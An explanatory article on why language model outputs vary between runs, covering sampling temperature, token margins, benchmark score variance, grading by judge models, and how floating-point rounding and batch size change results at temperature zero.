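# Which AI behaviours are sensitive to sampling and hardware nondeterminism

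## What does it mean for an AI's output to be sensitive to chance?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The same model can give two different replies to the same question. Some of that difference is deliberate, since most systems pick each piece partly at random. Some comes from the hardware, because processors round the long sums inside a model, and the rounding can change with the type of chip and the number of other requests the server is handling. Both also affect image generators and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps by operating software).

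How much sensitivity to chance matters depends on what has to stay the same. Two swapped words in a summary usually matter little. A medical answer that changes from one run to the next is more serious, and so is a model that refuses a dangerous request nine times and complies on the tenth. Digital circuits face a comparable problem with imperfect parts and solve it with error correction, returning each disturbed signal to the nearest valid value. A similar process might explain why language models are as reliable as they are, but that needs separate evidence.

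### From the text so far to the next token

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every step the model takes all the text so far and computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, a raw score: the higher the logit, the likelier the token. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

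pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. The name comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains.

Suppose the text is "She poured the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The token "tea", with logit 2, therefore has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The other columns use the same calculation, with the logits first divided by 0.5 or 2.

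| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| wine | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| milk | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the favourite and a high one spreads it out. The ranking stays the same throughout.

The simplest way to pick a token is to always take the one with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. People also call it temperature zero, because the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature T approaches zero. T can't be exactly zero in the formula, which divides by T.

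The alternative is sampling, where the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This can help avoid repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable text with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, produced bland, repetitive loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text instead, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together hold a fair amount of probability.

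Their remedy was top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1 in the example above, "tea" and "wine" together reach 0.910, so "milk" drops out and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. At temperature 2 the top two reach only 0.814, and "milk" stays in. (A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probability lies.)

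However the software picks a token, it appends that token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text. Each pick therefore affects all later ones. If one run draws "tea" and another draws "wine", the two runs have different inputs from then on, though they may still reach the same answer.

Computers normally take random draws from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how most current software for running models uses the generator, with a method known as the Gumbel-Max trick. The generator produces one noise value gᵢ per token from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and the software picks the token with the largest value of zᵢ + T·gᵢ. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities.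 Setting the seed fixes all the gᵢ, so the pick depends only on the logits.

### The margin

For most of what follows, one number matters more than the rest. The margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit at a given token, m = z₁ − z₂. At temperature 1 the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides them:

p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁) / exp(z₂) = exp(z₁ − z₂) = eᵐ

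In the example, the margin is 1 and the ratio at temperature 1 is 0.665 / 0.245, or about e (2.72). A margin of m at temperature T gives a ratio of e^(m/T), so the ratio in the example would be 7.39 at temperature 0.5 and 1.65 at temperature 2.

If only two tokens are possible, the favourite's probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its margin. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 3 gives the favourite 95 percent, and a margin of 5 gives it 99.3 percent. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a small error in the logits moves a probability near one half about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in open-weight models, which were run 50 times per setting on the same prompts while the other inputs processed alongside them on the chip varied. The logits varied by similar amounts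 everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only where they lay between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

The margin m determines how easily either kind of chance can change the chosen token. Under sampling, the second token overtakes the first when the noise difference T·(g₂ − g₁) exceeds m. Greedy decoding adds no such noise, so the choice changes only if rounding errors push the margin through zero. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the candidates were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent, a margin of about 0.12. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64, a margin of almost zero, and the two answers differed from that word on.

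### Two sources of chance

Sampling variation arises after the model computes its logits, when the software draws a token. Greedy decoding removes it, and a fixed seed makes it repeatable.

Numerical variation arises earlier, in the arithmetic that produces the logits. Computers round every intermediate result, and the order of the additions affects the rounding, so a different order can change the output even under greedy decoding.

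The distinction is common in the literature under various names. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) distinguish intentional from unintentional non-determinism in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates intentional randomness from implementation randomness. Fu and colleagues point out that raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, while numerical noise can change which token that is.

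A pseudorandom draw is repeatable only if the seed and the arithmetic are both fixed. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable AI computation, reports a test of this on its own software. With a fixed seed and identical programs on two separate machines with the same chip (Nvidia's H100), all 10,000 runs matched exactly, down to the last bit of the logits. Between the H100 and an older chip, the A100, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, which is tiny but enough that the same seed no longer guarantees the same draw.

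Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens matched when a second machine recomputed each pick from the same preceding text, with the same seed but arithmetic that could vary. But if 2 percent of tokens mismatched, independently of one another, only about 13 percent of 100-token replies would be identical. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google described its models' outputs as mostly deterministic, OpenAI recommended setting a seed to reduce the remaining variation, and Anthropic advised users to sample several times and compare.

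Replies collected months apart may differ because the provider has updated or replaced the model without notice, rather than by chance. Chauvin and colleagues developed a way to tell the two apart. Over two weeks in August 2025, they repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the next token, which fluctuated around a steady average. A change to the model shifts that average. Hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months found a number of likely changes, nine of them among 14 services at the provider Fireworks.

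### Four levels at which an output can hold

An AI's output can change in several ways, which are often confused. The exact text may change, or the answer it gives. The kind of behaviour may change, such as whether a model refuses or complies, or which method it uses to solve a problem. The average rate over many inputs may also change, such as the share of questions a model gets right. If the text stays identical, so does everything else, but the text can vary a lot without changing the rest.

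*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the wording changed but a reader would learn much the same thing about where Feynman was born.

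Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran each question ten times at temperature zero and counted how often all ten runs agreed on the exact text and on the extracted answer. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" differ in text but count as the same answer. On 250 logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 99.6 percent of the questions, but the same text for only 36.8 percent.

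Deciding whether two texts give the same answer is easy for multiple choice but harder for prose, so researchers often use another language model to judge. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), between 1 and 7 percent of outputs differed as strings of characters, but a model judged over 99 percent to be equivalent.

An AI judge's verdicts on whether two outputs are equivalent can also vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges repeatedly chose the better of two fixed responses at temperature 1, and about 14 percent of their verdicts changed between runs on the same input. Verdicts never changed on many of the 29 questions, but on some they were close to a coin toss. Choosing the better response is probably harder than recognising a paraphrase, so the rate may be different for judgements of equivalence.

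An AI system can use different methods on repeated runs of the same task with little effect on the result. This happened in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientific tasks. For eight of nine families of methods, scores differed by less than 0.06 between runs that used the family and runs that didn't. For the ninth, cheminformatics, the difference was as high as 0.235, but that figure comes from 20 runs over four tasks. Variation between repeats accounted for about a third of the variance in single-run scores, but the choice of method does not seem to be the main reason for it.

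The clearest example of an average staying the same while individual results change comes from *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on operating web page controls such as sliders and date pickers. GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice, using only screenshots, and passed 52.5 percent each time. But 48 tasks (17.3 percent) changed outcome between the runs, with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. Of the 146 tasks the agent passed in the first run, it passed only 122 in the second.

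Average pass rates vary little between runs because flips in opposite directions tend to cancel. If a task succeeds with probability q on each run, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the variance of the difference between the two results. If a share f of N tasks flips, and the tasks flip independently, the difference between the two runs' pass rates has a standard deviation of about √(f/N). With f = 0.173 and N = 278, this is 2.5 percentage points. The identical pass rates were therefore partly luck, but a gap of much more than five points would have been unusual.

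The average score stays steady only if the flips are independent and the test is large enough. A change that pushes many tasks in the same direction will move the average however many tasks there are. AIME'24, a mathematics test that Yuan and colleagues used, has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The same flip rate there would give a standard deviation of 7.6 points between runs.

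## Which answers change when the same question is sampled again?

A model's score on a fixed test moves from run to run, and the size of the movement depends on how often the model gets each question right. Let pᵢ be the probability that one sampled answer to question i is correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a single answer has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is 0.25 when pᵢ is one half, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. If the same n questions are run K times with independent draws, the variance of the average score is

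Var(score) = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (nK)

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. For 30 questions that all have p = 0.5, one run has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. For 500 such questions, it is 2.2 points. Averaging eight runs of the 30-question test reduces the standard deviation from 9.1 to 3.2 points. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

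### Why some questions repeat and others flip

A model's test score varies most between runs when the model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and always fails the other half would also score 50 percent, but its score would never change.

On real tests, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that each question's probability of a correct answer, pᵢ, fits a U-shaped curve well, with many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. The curve is a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ, where μ is the model's average score. Under this curve, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is μ(1 − μ)/2, half of what it would be if all questions were equally hard. For a model that scores 50 percent, about 59 percent of the questions have pᵢ between 0.1 and 0.9, and these produce about 90 percent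 of the flips between right and wrong answers. The remaining 41 percent nearly always get the same result, right or wrong.

The standard deviations below, in percentage points, are for a model that scores 50 percent.

| Questions | All at p = 0.5, one run | U-shaped, one run | U-shaped, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

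Measured values mostly fall in this range. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeated each evaluation eight times and found standard deviations below 5 points on the AIME mathematics tests, below 2 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and below 0.5 on its other benchmarks. Even an average of several runs can be noisy on a test as small as AIME. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) drew 128 answers per problem on two small mathematics tests and split them into 16 sets of eight. A score based on one set had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs may disagree on AIME 2025.

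*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports higher figures, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds for each of nine models. The largest were on AIME'24 (30 questions) and AMC'23 (40 questions). If answers are sampled independently, the true standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points on 30 questions or 7.9 on 40, so the upper figures may be gaps between the best and worst runs.

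*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, tests every model three times on each benchmark, changing only the seed. The average scores were mostly stable, with almost 90 percent of the results varying by less than 1 point. The least stable benchmark, which has 100 questions about long documents, had a mean standard deviation of 3.1 points. On the large benchmarks, such as ArabicMMLU with its roughly 14,000 exam questions, the mean standard deviation was 0.2 points or less.

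The answers to the exam questions were not necessarily much more stable. Rearranging the earlier relation between flips and scores gives the share of questions that flip between two runs as 2nσ², where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. This share is about 19 percent for the 100 long-document questions. For ArabicMMLU, a standard deviation of 0.2 points would still allow about one answer in nine to flip. The real share may be lower, but a steady score on a test of that size is weak evidence that individual answers are stable.

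### Error bars and comparisons between models

The formula so far treats the questions as fixed, which is right if those exact questions are all that matters. Usually a test is meant to measure a broader skill, and its questions are a sample from many that the test's makers could have chosen. A different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds a term for this:

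Var(score) = (Var(p) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K) / n

Var(p) is the variance of the success probability from question to question, and more runs shrink only the other term. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but cutting it by more than two thirds requires more questions.

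With a single run, the two terms always add up to μ(1 − μ), however the probabilities are spread. A 95 percent error bar extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the average. For a model that scores 50 percent on 500 questions, this gives 4.4 points each way. The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for questions that share a passage, compared with 0.44 when treating them as unrelated.

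Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their separate error bars, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. This method uses the standard error of the differences in score on each question. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At about 50 percent accuracy, two models must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and pairing them while also averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

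Averaging helps this much because the chance variation in answers is usually larger than the variation left between questions once they are paired. Wang found this on many tests at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Small differences still take many runs to establish. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

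### Facts, arithmetic, exams and code

The studies below show how large the effects are, but they don't give a clear ranking of tasks from stable to unstable because they used different models and tests.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested recall of little-known facts at temperatures 0 and 1, using 1,094 questions and four open-weight models of between 31 and 120 billion parameters. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Qwen3.6-35B went from 15.8 percent at temperature 0 to 16.0 percent at temperature 1, a difference of two questions. The number of questions that gained complete recall did not differ significantly from the number that lost it for any model. These results don't show how many individual facts flipped, but since Qwen3.6-35B had complete recall on only about 16 percent of questions, most of its answers that repeat must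 be wrong or incomplete.

In arithmetic, a small share of answers changes between runs even under greedy decoding. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on several wordings of each of 902 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of outcomes changed, about equally often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and accuracy did not shift. These changes come from numerical variation, and sampling would add to them. Because each problem had several wordings, these few changes were enough to alter the measured success rate of about one problem in ten for the three models with detailed figures.

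Multiple-choice exams give similarly steady totals. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model and prompt five times on questions about project management. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.58 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The study warns that a model can be consistently wrong, for instance because it misreads restrictive wording every time. Results are as repeatable on a question with p near 0 as on one with p near 1, so getting the same answer again is only weak evidence that it is right.

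Code shows the largest swings here, partly because of how the results are scored. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. MiniMax-M2's ratings were 1832, 1503 and 1483. The highest is 349 points above the lowest, and under the standard Elo formula a player with that lead should win about 88 percent of games. Kimi K2's ratings stayed between 1919 and 1948. A contest has only a few problems and the hard ones count heavily, so one extra solution can change the rating a lot. In a single contest, the gap between two runs reached 1,348 points.

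### Open-ended writing and questions without an answer key

Longer writing has many features that can vary separately. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), several models answered the same clinical questions three times and supported their claims with word-for-word quotations. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 625, 655 and 595 sentences in the three rounds, and supported 49.6, 44.4 and 51.2 percent of its claims with a quotation. GPT-5.4 wrote between 549 and 559 sentences, and supported 99.8, 100 and 100 percent of its claims. This fits the pattern for right and wrong answers, where a habit that a model nearly always follows varies less between samples than one it follows about half the time.

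Opinions, moral judgements and forecasts often have no answer key when the model gives them. The same arithmetic applies if p is the probability that the model picks a given option. A model that favours one side of a moral dilemma 60 percent of the time disagrees with itself in 48 percent of pairs of runs, and one that favours it 98 percent of the time does so in about 4 percent. Researchers have to measure how often models are divided like this for each kind of question. Wang's data come entirely from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of question. Refusals raise the same issue, but the rare cases matter more.

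### When a model does the grading

Many of these tests rely on another language model to mark the answers, and its marks can vary too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports repeated tests of Jev, a specialised grading model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. Over five passes on a set of chemistry answers, about 3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. The probability moved at least once in 64 to 96 percent of cases, depending on how the question to Jev was framed, but a small movement changes the verdict only when the probability is near 0.5. Similarly, a small movement in token probabilities changes which token is chosen only when the leading candidates are close.

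Grades on a scale with several levels are probably less stable than yes-or-no verdicts, because the scale has more dividing lines. In the same study, a general language model, Luna, graded 82 cases twice on such scales and gave 71 of them the same grade both times. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response at temperature 0.7. At least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that response.

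A judge model's consistency also depends on the task and the quality being judged. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between three runs of the same judge with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on both SummaC, a test based on summaries, and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Its alpha came close to 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement, on SummaC but was only 0.563 on MT-Bench, where it gave the same judgement in all three runs in 61.3 percent of cases. Judges were much less consistent about the fluency of a summary than about its coherence.

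Averages of many scores vary less than individual scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The Jais team avoided this source of variation by having its judges decode greedily, although a greedy judge can still make the same mistake every time.

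### Does a lower temperature give better answers?

A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable. People often assume that it also makes them more accurate, but the two can come apart.

Miller uses true-or-false questions that a model answers in a single token to show how greedy decoding can change the average score. Let p be the probability that the model samples the correct answer to a question. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly when p = 0.6 and always answers incorrectly when p = 0.4. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these changes cancel and the average score stays at 50 percent. If they are spread evenly between one third and 1, the score rises from 66.7 percent to 75 percent. But if every question has p = 0.4, the score falls from 40 percent to zero.

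Greedy decoding can therefore hide progress. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 on a set of such questions, the model's score rises from 10 to 40 percent under sampling but stays at zero under greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* claims more broadly that some abilities visibly grow with model size under sampling but seem to disappear when only greedy answers are counted.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get smaller error bars. When the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, greedy decoding removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from sampling answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total was about the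 same.

With longer answers there is a further complication, because the likeliest token at each step need not lead to the likeliest final answer. Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and only the 40 percent start leads to a wrong answer. Sampling then gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and greedy decoding never does. (Majority voting, which takes the commonest of several sampled answers, makes use of this.)

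In practice, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often has little effect. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), the largest study here, comes from the company Kamiwaza AI and tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with eight runs each. Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60 percent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, although for a few models the gap was 7 to 9.

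Roig also reports that higher temperatures reduced fabrication (invented answers to questions about things that are not in the documents) in 53 percent of the combinations. This is not good evidence that raising the temperature generally makes a model invent less, because Roig compared three higher temperatures with temperature zero. If temperature made no difference, temperature zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the combinations, and it had the lowest rate in 47 percent.

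In other results, the effect of temperature depends on the model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures between 0 and 1. The success rate of ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 54 percent at temperature 0 to 42 percent at temperature 1, while two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. In *TAAF* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about records of running software fell from 82.5 percent at temperature 0.1 to 77.7 percent at 0.3. It partly recovered at 0.5 and then declined again, a pattern that is probably at least partly due to chance. The best temperature may also vary by question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes earlier work in which spreading samples over a range of temperatures did better than using a single one.

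### Loops at low temperature and collapse at high temperature

The effects are larger when a model fails to finish its answer. At temperature 0, this usually happens because the model gets stuck in a loop. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest continuation, so once that is a repeated phrase, the model keeps repeating it. Holtzman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, and it still happens with long inputs. When Roig gave Llama 3.1 8B documents totalling 128,000 tokens, 14 percent of its answers reached the length limit at temperature 0, compared with 2 percent at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rate was 2.6 percent at temperature 0 and 0.05 percent at temperature 1. With 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no such failures.

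Heavily compressed models can have the same problem. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights stored in 2 bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and cut the share of answers with loops from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B was too badly damaged for this to help. Its accuracy stayed at 16 to 17 percent, and nearly all of its answers looped or hit the limit at both temperatures.

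High temperatures can also make some models much less accurate. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, six models scored 17 to 38 points lower at 1.3 than at 0.7. The other seven lost at most 10 points. The test had only 50 questions, each sampled three times, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

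In the fragile models, the share of answers that hit the length limit or never stated a result rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models did not choose wrong options more often. La Rosa had an AI model label a sample of the outputs with the temperature hidden. Among the Llama-3.1-8B answers in the sample that hit the limit, it labelled all those at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text and all those at 0.7 as coherent but cut off. When Llama-3.1-8B completed an answer at 1.3, its accuracy was within a point of greedy decoding, and the same was true of two other fragile models.

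A small risk at each token can add up to a collapse like this. If one token in a thousand causes an error that the answer never recovers from, about 18 percent of 200-token answers and 33 percent of 400-token answers will fail. This may partly explain why most of the fragile models lost far less on the shorter GSM8K answers. Training also matters. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in later training, yet Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.

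Methods such as top-p, which drop the least likely tokens before sampling, recovered most of the loss. For each fragile model La Rosa tested with these methods, the best one brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the models that had held their accuracy, no method beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, which are close to the usual defaults. The test had too few questions to rule out a real gain of up to 9 points.

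## Why can the same prompt give different text at temperature zero?

Under greedy decoding, the text can change only if the logits do. On most servers, the logits vary slightly between runs because the order of additions inside the model can change.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits. It stores 1000 as 1.00 × 10³. The sum 1000 + 4 needs four digits, so the computer rounds it back to 1000 and the 4 disappears. The result of a longer sum then depends on the grouping:

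(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

The exact total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the way the numbers are grouped can change the result.

Thinking Machines showed that the order of addition can change a floating-point sum. They used 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero. Adding these eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

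That test used a very precise number format, but language models use coarser ones. BF16, a common choice, has 7 stored fraction bits and can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves the total at 256, because each sum rounds back down, whereas adding 2 once gives 258. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that programs for the largest operations usually keep the running total in the more precise FP32. This makes the errors much smaller, but the programs often convert the finished total back to BF16. If the total is close to the midpoint between two neighbouring BF16 values, which are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart, a tiny difference in FP32 can change which one the computer stores.

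### Do parallel cores finish in random order?

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at the same time. A long sum may have to combine results from several cores. A common explanation for varying outputs was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions changes by chance, and so does the rounding.

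In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines objected that a typical language model uses no atomic adds in its forward pass, the computation that turns the input text into logits. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When several cores do share a sum, they can store their partial results, which a final step adds in a fixed order. As a check, the laboratory multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

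*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, in tests of models from several developers, results matched exactly as long as the GPU model, software, number format and number of chips stayed the same. But some models with weights stored as integers used atomic adds, and their results varied unpredictably. So the older explanation, atomic adds, is right for some models but can't explain why most of them vary.

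### How other users' traffic changes the rounding

Even if the arithmetic repeats exactly on the same input, the same prompt can give different text because the batch, the group of requests that a server computes together, changes. Reading a model's weights from memory is slow, so the server reads them once for many requests. New requests join the batch and finished ones leave between tokens, so a user's prompt may share the chip with three others at one moment and thirty soon after.

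The small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, known as kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with rows of four numbers that two cores have to add up. If there is only one row, the cores take half of it each. If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. Suppose a row contains 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three digits:

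One row: (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

Four rows: ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1000

The numbers in the other rows play no part in this sum. Only the number of rows matters.

Thinking Machines showed the same effect on a real GPU by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results, each a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, differed by up to 1,669. Yet running either version again on the same system should give exactly the same numbers. A server is deterministic in that the same set of requests, batched in the same way, would always get the same replies. But users can't see or control each other's requests, so the variation looks random to each user. Servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

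Changing the batch only sometimes affects the result, because kernels switch methods only at certain sizes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent the same request under 26 conditions, most of which changed the batch or the request's place in it, and compared the probabilities of its first 16 tokens. With the default settings of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, the probabilities changed at the bit level in 9 conditions for Llama-3.1-70B and in 5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

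### Making three operations batch-invariant

The remedy is batch invariance. Suppose a kernel F processes a batch X of n requests, and the result for the request in position i is Fₙ(X)ᵢ. Zhao and colleagues define F as batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

for all batches X and X′, all sizes n and m, and all positions i and j. In words, the same request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch, however large the batch is and wherever the request sits in it. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an equivalent definition and adds two conditions: the results must match to the last bit, and the hardware and software must stay the same.

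Many of a model's operations process each number separately, so the order of addition can't affect their results. Thinking Machines identified three operations that involve long sums.

The simplest example is RMSNorm, which rescales the list of numbers that the model holds for each token. It divides each number by the root mean square of the list, which requires adding up thousands of squares. Normally one core handles the whole list for a token. When the batch has fewer tokens than the chip has cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never splits a list, so some cores sit idle. This adds little time, because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

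Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of many products, and the kernel divides the table of results into rectangular tiles, with one core per tile. If the table is 1,024 by 1,024 and the tiles are 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel may then split each sum among several cores, which is called split-K. For small batches it may also use different hardware instructions, which add the numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch, and never splits a sum. Thinking Machines reported a speed loss of about 20 percent compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a loss of 63 percent at peak speed for the same kernels, on one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B.

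Attention is the hardest of the three operations to make consistent. For each new token, the model computes a weighted average over the tokens before it, so the sum grows with the text. The model caches values for earlier tokens, and some kernels process cached and new tokens separately. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing them separately takes three blocks and then two, while processing all 128 together takes four, so the sum is grouped differently. Putting the new tokens into the cache first and then processing everything in the same blocks fixes this. Otherwise, even someone with a server to themselves could get different text depending on how much of the prompt was cached from an earlier request.

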